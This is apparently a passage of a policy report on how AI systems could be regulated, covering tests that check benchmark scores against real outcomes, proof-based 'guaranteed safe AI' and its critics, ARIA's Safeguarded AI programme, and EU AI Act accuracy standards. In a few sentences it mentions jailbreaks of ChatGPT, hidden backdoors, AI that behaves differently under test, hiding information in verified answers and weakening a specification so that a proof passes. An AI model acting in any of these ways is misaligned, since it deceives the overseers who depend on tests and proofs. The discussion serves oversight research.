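For software that drafts discharge letters, the outcome that matters is how many letters still contain a medication error after the doctor has signed them. A regulator could choose ten products with a wide range of scores on the shared test, assign them to wards at random and have pharmacists check the signed letters. Researchers would use seven of the products to work out how errors fall as scores rise, then predict the error rates for the other three. If about 5% of letters contained an error, checking 500 letters per product would measure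 each rate to within about two percentage points.

If the predictions were correct within that margin, the regulator could accept the score in place of a trial for the next product. But products with high scores might have as many errors as the others, perhaps because doctors catch most errors in all the letters or trust the better software too much. In that case the score would be no basis for approval, and every product would need its own trial.

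The result would apply only to the use in the study. A relationship that holds for doctors who check letters could fail for patients who ask a chatbot about their own prescriptions, because the patients are not trained to spot mistakes.

Until such a study exists, a regulator can trust low scores more than high ones, at least where the evidence resembles METR's. It could set a minimum score to keep the weakest products out of hospital wards, while the others go on to a trial.

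The regulator would also have to repeat the study after the threshold became law, because a score that predicts errors well when makers have no special reason to raise it may stop predicting them once sales depend on it. If scores then rise but medication errors do not fall, the regulator should stop accepting the score.

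## Can proofs cover a whole system acting in the world?

The proof about the hypothetical emergency brake covers only what happens after the network reports a pedestrian. A regulator would rather have a guarantee that the car will not hit people, which also depends on the camera, the road and the pedestrian. Some researchers believe such guarantees are possible, even for AI far more capable than a car's software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and they expect it to become technically feasible soon.

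### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader programme, with Tegmark and Omohundro among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

- *A world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the car, it would include how hard the brakes work on different roads and how fast pedestrians can move.
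- *A safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, such as a maximum chance of hitting a pedestrian per hour of driving.
- *A verifier* checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can check.

A verifier needs a world model to relate an AI's actions to their consequences. Without one, it can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs, as the tools in the verification competition do. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect.

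Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
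| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: a panel of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

An ordinary benchmark is a level 2 verifier, while strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling a car's sensors more rigorously than the people around it. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another, so a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model produces an exact proof about a simulator that may be wrong.

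Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. Test results can stop holding after release, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. They also mean little for an AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

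Proponents of formal guarantees compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling more than proof, because structural engineers calculate loads and add safety margins without proving that a bridge will stand.

### What a proof relative to a model is worth

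Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the chance of harm in a year is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The proof does not cover that case, so a cautious regulator has to assume that harm would follow. The overall limit is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is about 1%, or 10,000 times the proved figure. Tightening the proof to one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve it. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If it led to harm one time in a hundred, the total would be about 0.01%, but the developer would need separate evidence for that rate.

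Errors in the model also accumulate over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality at no less than

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 1 in 10,000, the result is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. One suggested remedy is to verify the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps most if the developer checks the model against new observations in between.

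The value of *ε* has to come from observation. By the rule of three, showing that the model is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 steps takes about 30,000 independent observations that all agree with it. The programme therefore still depends on testing, but this testing is more practical because every hard stop on a wet road tests an assumption about braking, while fatal crashes are rare. The developer can also reuse a well-tested world model for the next version of the AI, so the same testing supports many products.

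### Can anyone build the world model?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. The engineers of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to rule out certain software faults, but they had not proved anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave roughly 80% of the risk.

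*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and any conclusion that follows from this holds whatever the exact temperature is. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen, and usually for more. The same idea answers Dickson's objection that nobody can collect complete data about the starting conditions, since a range for each quantity may be enough.

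The reply is correct in principle, but this kind of caution can make a product much less useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement, 1 metre from the path of the invented car. Nobody can predict whether the pedestrian will step out, so the model allows any movement at up to 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could reach the car's path within a third of a second.

At speed *v*, with braking of 8 metres per second squared and no delay, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is at least that far ahead, the car can stop in time. If the pedestrian is less than *v*/3 metres ahead, the car reaches the crossing point before the pedestrian does. To leave no dangerous distance in between, *v*²/16 must be no more than *v*/3, which limits the car to 5.3 metres per second, or 19 km/h. If the model also allows for someone running at 6 metres per second, the limit falls below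 10 km/h.

A carmaker that wants its cars to pass pedestrians at normal speeds has to assume that the pedestrians will usually stay on the pavement, and the guarantee depends on that assumption being correct. Dickson's first objection still applies wherever safety depends on what people do, but not to well-understood machinery with reasonable margins.

Proofs are harder to achieve in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would take a physical simulation of a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for a full simulation are also missing. Google researchers took years to map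 about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

The reply proposes an easier check, in which a program would compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. A virus that cannot enter a cell cannot infect it. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not need to simulate a whole body. However, it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The reply also concedes that the wider system of biological defences built on this check is beyond current capabilities. It therefore does not answer Dickson's objection for arbitrary sequences.

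A narrower guarantee is more realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of sequences, the proof needs a model of the machine but not of the human body. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

### Does the proof describe this device?

Even if the proof is correct, a buyer may not know whether it applies to the machine in front of them. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit that its certificate omits. Checking every wire might mean taking the machine apart. A chatbot's users can check even less, because the software runs on the provider's computers. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical products would require intensive, continuous inspection.

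The reply proposes linking the certificate to the system cryptographically and running the system on tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that the software matches the verified version, but not that a brake pad is as thick as the model assumes. The regulator needs inspections for that, as with any other car. The remaining difficulty is building hardware that can be trusted to report what software it is running.

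Ammann still lists this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme. Someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for now, although it is more a problem of engineering and inspection than a limit on what proofs can cover.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

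*Formal Verification is Overrated* raises different objections. Hatfield-Dodds, who wrote it, maintains Hypothesis, a testing library used by about a million software developers, and favours formal verification as one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle usefully, and that proofs may be irrelevant to the real system if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

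This objection is strong against proofs about the network itself, as the scale limits of network verification show. It is weaker against the 2024 programme, which can instead check the AI's output or rely on a verified backup.

Even when outputs are checked, a highly capable AI could hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. The reply suggests also proving that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of hidden information. But few engineering problems have a single acceptable answer, so the developer would have to add rules that leave only one, such as choosing the cheapest design and breaking ties alphabetically.

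Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that a developer who uses a world model still has to convince others that it matches reality, and could spend that time studying the threats directly. The reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least states them openly.

Which of them is right depends on whether the model is easier to check than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. The physics of braking is similarly simpler than a network that drives. But a model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice would be at least as hard to check as the chatbot, so moving the problem to the model would not help.

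Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace general AI, because ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and because a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer automatically. This objection also holds, since a verified program can limit what an agent can break but does not make the agent's goals safe.

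### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

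The plan then changed several times. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

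In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the need in cybersecurity is urgent and that AI progress has disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk models from general release. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

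ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, describes eight-week rounds. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the result and choosing a new target. The red team can watch the whole development process. It looks for the failures that a proof may miss, such as an incomplete specification or a false assumption about the hardware.

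As of 2 December 2026, ARIA's account of the programme included no performance measurements for any demonstrator. The most concrete physical project it describes is about medicine supply. The project's team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply chains, and is now working with industrial partners on products. ARIA gives no figures for shortages avoided or for how often the models were wrong.

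The changes of plan delay evidence on whether physical systems can be given guarantees. ARIA did not give technical failure as a reason for the changes, so they do not show that such guarantees are impossible. The first projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in 2027.

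### What cheap proofs change

Finding a proof can take years, but a small program called a proof checker can confirm each step mechanically, whether a person or an AI found the proof. This matters more now that AI can find difficult proofs. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 by writing its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

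Software verification used to be extremely labor-intensive. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The proof for CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and runs to about 100,000 lines.

AI can now do much of this work on smaller programs. A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications tested "vericoding", in which a model is given a specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. ARIA reports that standard language models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's team is now applying vericoding to the messaging app Signal.

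These rates mean something different from the scores on SWE-bench Verified. When a model fails a vericoding task, the checker rejects its work, so the developer gets no program rather than a faulty one and can try again. If attempts were independent, a model with a 27% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the model would fail some tasks on every attempt.

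*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* also describes the use of the same method on zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The organisation behind Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

That property also shows how much depends on the specification. A program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it. To rule this out, someone has to add requirements about the size of the compressed file and whether other programs can read it. An AI that keeps failing to prove a demanding specification might propose a weaker one, and the checker would accept a proof of that instead.

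Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and so far that looks largely right. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to read carefully. AI can help by producing surprising cases that a draft specification allows, such as the compressor that does not compress, but a person still has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

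For small programs, the main difficulty has therefore begun to shift from writing the proof to writing the specification. For large ones, both remain difficult, because the effort of proof has grown steeply with size. Engineers also lack precise specifications for some of the hardware that programs run on. Manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and the ambiguities appear only when two versions behave differently. For physical systems, easier proofs do little to reduce the 1% doubt about the model in the earlier example.

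### Where a whole-system proof is credible

The best existing evidence comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017. It put verified software into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break the software. The guarantee covered attacks on the software, not whether the helicopter could crash.

Network attacks suit proof well because the attacker can only send data, and the developer can specify how the program must respond to all of it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections to power grids and water systems. But ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of cyberattack costs come from attacks that do not involve phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers. Proofs about the software would not reduce the remaining costs.

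Proofs are next most promising for machines with well-understood physics and a reliable backup. A proof can cover the whole control loop of such a machine, assuming that its sensors, brakes and surroundings stay within stated limits. Regulators should still require tests of those limits, just as aviation authorities require tests of verified software on hardware.

The reply's author does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The author also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends applying the approach to power grids, supply chains and industrial research instead.

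A convincing demonstration would put a learned controller to work among people. For example, a company could publish the world model, the specification and the certificate, then send 30 delivery robots to 30 hospitals. Suppose the certified limit is less than one collision with a person per 10,000 hours of operation, counting only contact at more than walking pace. If every robot worked for 1,000 hours without such a collision, the combined 30,000 hours would support that limit by the rule of three.

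The trial should also answer the sceptics' objections. Inspectors could pick robots at random and check them against the certificate, while an independent team tries to cause a collision. The robots would also have to deliver supplies about as fast as unverified ones. Halfway through, the company could replace the learned controller and verify the new one within days, which would show an advantage over road testing.

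The robots should also record every time their surroundings fall outside the world model, for instance when a floor is more slippery than the model allows. If this happened often, it would support Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds even if nobody was hurt, because the proof would not have applied at those times.

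## Who should decide how good is good enough?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". A test can estimate a system's accuracy, and a proof can sometimes show that it never falls below a given level, but someone still has to choose what level is appropriate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) works through that choice for software used to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

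"Accuracy" in the Act means more than the share of correct answers. The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines it as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and calls for assessors to consider the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's preamble ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the general state of the art. Providers must list and justify their metrics in their technical documentation, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for particular groups of people. None of these rules gives a figure for accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling had clarified what "appropriate" means.

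### Four choices behind one number

The provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues start from an app advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that a program could reach a similar figure by never reporting it.

Suppose 100,000 people use an app that checks for melanoma, and 200 of them have it. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800. Of two hypothetical alternatives, Product A detects 95% of melanomas and clears 90% of healthy people, while Product B detects 80% and clears 98%.

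| | Always "no" | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 190 | 160 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,980 | 1,996 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A different system scores best on each metric, because each metric counts a missed melanoma as equal to a different number of false alarms. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. Balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 499 false alarms, simply because there are 499 healthy people for every sick one. If melanoma were twice as common, the ratio would fall to 249, although missing a case would be just as bad.

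A provider could instead openly set the number of false alarms, *U*, that count as much as one missed melanoma. The total harm, measured in false alarms, is then 10*U* + 9,980 for Product A and 40*U* + 1,996 for Product B. The two are equal when *U* is about 266. Product A does the least harm when *U* is higher than that, and Product B does when *U* is between about 12 and 266. Below about 12, the program that never finds anything does the least harm.

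Measuring the software cannot determine the ratio *U*. A missed melanoma may go untreated, while a false alarm causes worry and an unnecessary examination. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a ratio is itself a value judgement, since some people reject weighing a death against the efficiency of a health service. A provider can avoid the ratio by reporting each kind of error separately, which makes the product easier for outsiders to judge. But it must still make the same judgement when it decides how many errors of each kind to accept.

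The choice of test data can change the result as much as the choice of metric. If the provider tests Product A on 1,000 photographs of melanomas and 1,000 of harmless moles, 90% of its alarms will be correct, compared with fewer than 2% among the 100,000 users.

An overall rate can also hide a weak result for one group. Suppose 20 of the 200 people with melanoma have dark skin, and Product A finds 14 of their cancers and 176 of the other 180. That is 98% of cancers in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller group's rate is 48% to 85%. The provider can collect more photographs, but it has to decide which differences matter, such as skin colour, sex, age or the type of camera. Combinations can also be underrepresented, since a test set with the right share of women and the right share of Black people may still have too few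 Black women.

The threshold depends on how the software is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software should outperform dermatologists if it takes over their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients. Lower performance may be enough if the software only supplements visits to a family doctor. Even "better than a dermatologist" doesn't specify whether the software must outperform an average dermatologist or the best one.

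### The provider, the committee, the regulator and the legislature

Under the AI Act, the provider currently makes most of these choices. The best argument for this is that the provider knows the product, its data and its intended use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for all high-risk uses. They want providers to choose deliberately, with advice from several disciplines, and to document the values behind their choices.

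The obvious objection to letting providers decide is that they profit from a lenient threshold. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-assessment on emotion-recognition software from an interactive film installation, using a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version failed, partly because its data contained too little information about race and age to test fairness. The team found better data, improved the model and passed it on the criteria they examined. Technical tests also revealed faults that a document review could have missed.

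Self-assessment can therefore improve a product. But the same people built and judged the improved version, and they covered only two of the questionnaire's six subjects, partly for lack of time. They were studying the certification process and published their code, so they had little to lose if it failed. A company with a launch date has more reason to stop at the first passing result.

A standards committee can agree on methods that no single provider can adjust to suit its own product. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes the specialist and industry expertise that a committee brings together. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing work by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, expect committees to avoid hard questions of value. The draft standards so far support this expectation on thresholds, since they let the provider set the passing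 score.

Committees still make value choices when they recommend metrics. CEN-CENELEC's draft on computer vision, for example, offers balanced accuracy to correct for rare cases. A provider who used it for the melanoma app would treat one missed cancer as equal to 499 false alarms, even if nobody on the committee or in the company had discussed that ratio.

A sector regulator is better placed to discuss how good is good enough. A health agency can find out how much a late diagnosis shortens lives and how many extra appointments dermatologists can handle, and it can consult patients as well as manufacturers. It can also revise the threshold when the evidence changes. This argument is weaker for uses such as hiring, where nobody can observe most errors.

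The case for the legislature is that choosing between missed cancers and unnecessary appointments means deciding who bears the harm, and voters can remove legislators who decide badly. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, takes the related position that standardisation must remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. But a parliament can't set *U* for every product, and it changes laws slowly. It could more realistically set a principle, such as that screening software must not perform worse than the existing service for any large group of patients. A regulator could then turn the principle into numbers.

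### The dispute over standards committees

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act standards, and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September (Anjinho, 2025).

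The complaint relies on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. It cites *James Elliott Construction* (2016) for the point that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting of these standards should be as open as other EU lawmaking.

On industry's influence, the European Commission replied that it has no official statistics, but that in a survey begun in March 2025, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. But an independent consultant may have corporate clients, which is why the complaint asked consultants to disclose them. A headcount also doesn't measure who has time to write the drafts.

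The committee's leadership gives the Commission better evidence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their standards work, including AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

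Corporate Europe Observatory also wants rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every AI provider and its engineers. That is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but a weak reason to keep their employers secret. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

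That business model includes selling the texts, which makes them harder to criticise. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because copyright restricts access to the standard's own. The 2024 ruling should improve access to finished standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once it has been cited in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the duty now covers EN 18286, the quality-management standard cited in 2026.

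Disclosure on request is still less convenient than free publication. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, the Commission's head of standards policy said that the Court's rulings require standards to be public, free and accessible (EESC, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) support letting people read harmonised standards for free but want to keep their copyright.

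The ruling did not settle access to the drafting process. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission says these documents have no legal effect and that disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. A patients' group can comment on a draft during the public enquiry but may therefore never learn who argued for a weaker version.

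Challenging a finished standard is difficult too. Only EU countries and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, so a patient with an undetected melanoma cannot. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. If the law's only criterion is "appropriate", the Commission has little to check a choice such as the 499-to-1 ratio against.

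The Commission's review does have some force, however. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as meeting the Act's quality-management duty, because the standard uses a different concept of risk.

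The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it leaves open whether a committee should make value choices at all.

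*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation law with one that adds requirements for transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. ANEC also wants a permanent team from several disciplines inside the Commission to assess standards.

If the Commission wrote the requirements itself, as common specifications, the public would not automatically have more say. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends using them only in exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any for the AI Act.

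### Robustness depends on the use

Another criticism, from Tamponi and colleagues, is that standards written for every sector may be too vague to apply. "Robust" has no clear meaning until someone states which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. A self-driving car needs protection against people who manipulate its inputs, but an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not.

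Two studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first used a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples and tested it against six kinds of deliberate manipulation. The second used a network that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained on images from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Both studies measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the change in images. For either product, either test would meet a standard that required only "a robustness test", even though the first would not reveal whether a network works in another country and the second would not reveal whether an attacker can fool it.

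Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered alternative. A horizontal standard would define shared terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the changes that matter there, their causes and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, where providers could report their experience and propose new tests. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this fits the Commission's request for at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing between them.

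The domain standards would make it harder for a provider to pick an irrelevant test. A provider could propose a test to the repository that its product happens to pass, so new proposals would be for information only until the standards bodies had reviewed them. Someone in each domain would still have to decide the main question of how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

### The benchmarks the Act asks for

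Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't require it to adopt any. Tamponi and colleagues add that the Act doesn't specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should create and maintain it.

Little had visibly come of this by early 2026, when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether such benchmarks were being developed or what form they would take. Even a good benchmark would address only part of the problem, because Article 15(2) concerns the technical side of measurement. For melanoma, a benchmark could provide a shared set of photographs and a rule for counting errors, but it would not determine whether about 8,000 fewer false alarms are worth 30 more missed cancers, which is the choice between Product A and Product B. Meeting a benchmark would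 also not create a presumption of conformity unless a harmonised standard or common specification included it.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed performance threshold can become outdated because the test has aged or because better products have appeared. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose severalfold in less than a year.

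Suppose a regulator requires melanoma software to detect 90% of cases, and a few years later most products detect 98%. A product that barely passes would miss 20 of the 200 melanomas in the example, while most competitors would miss 4. The harm from a missed case has not changed, but there is no longer a good reason to tolerate so many. A requirement can also be too demanding, as when NHTSA had to propose a later deadline for its emergency-brake rule.

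Because the AI Act ties the required level of performance to the state of the art, that level can rise without a new law. But a provider can't know in advance when 90% will stop being appropriate, and two national authorities may disagree about whether it still is.

A rule that refers to a benchmark has a similar problem. If it cites one edition, the test will become outdated. If it cites "the latest version", whoever maintains the benchmark can make a lawful product unlawful by publishing harder photographs, without any vote or consultation.

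A better rule would separate the test from the required level. It could require the software to detect at least two percentage points more melanomas than a panel of dermatologists examining the same photographs, with a similar condition for false alarms. A public laboratory would replace the photographs each year and keep them secret. If the panel found 90% of melanomas in the old set and 86% in a harder new one, the passing score would move from 92% to 88%, while the standard of care stayed the same. Each set would need to be large, because even with 1,000 melanomas the panel's score would have a margin of error of about two points. The laboratory would also need to keep the panel's skill constant, for example by having new members read some of the old photographs.

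Raising the requirement from two points to five would then be a separate decision, which the sector regulator could make after consulting the public, publishing its reasons and giving providers notice. The regulator would also have to decide what happens to products already in use, since the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. A two-year deadline might give providers time to retrain their software, but patients would rely on the older versions until then.
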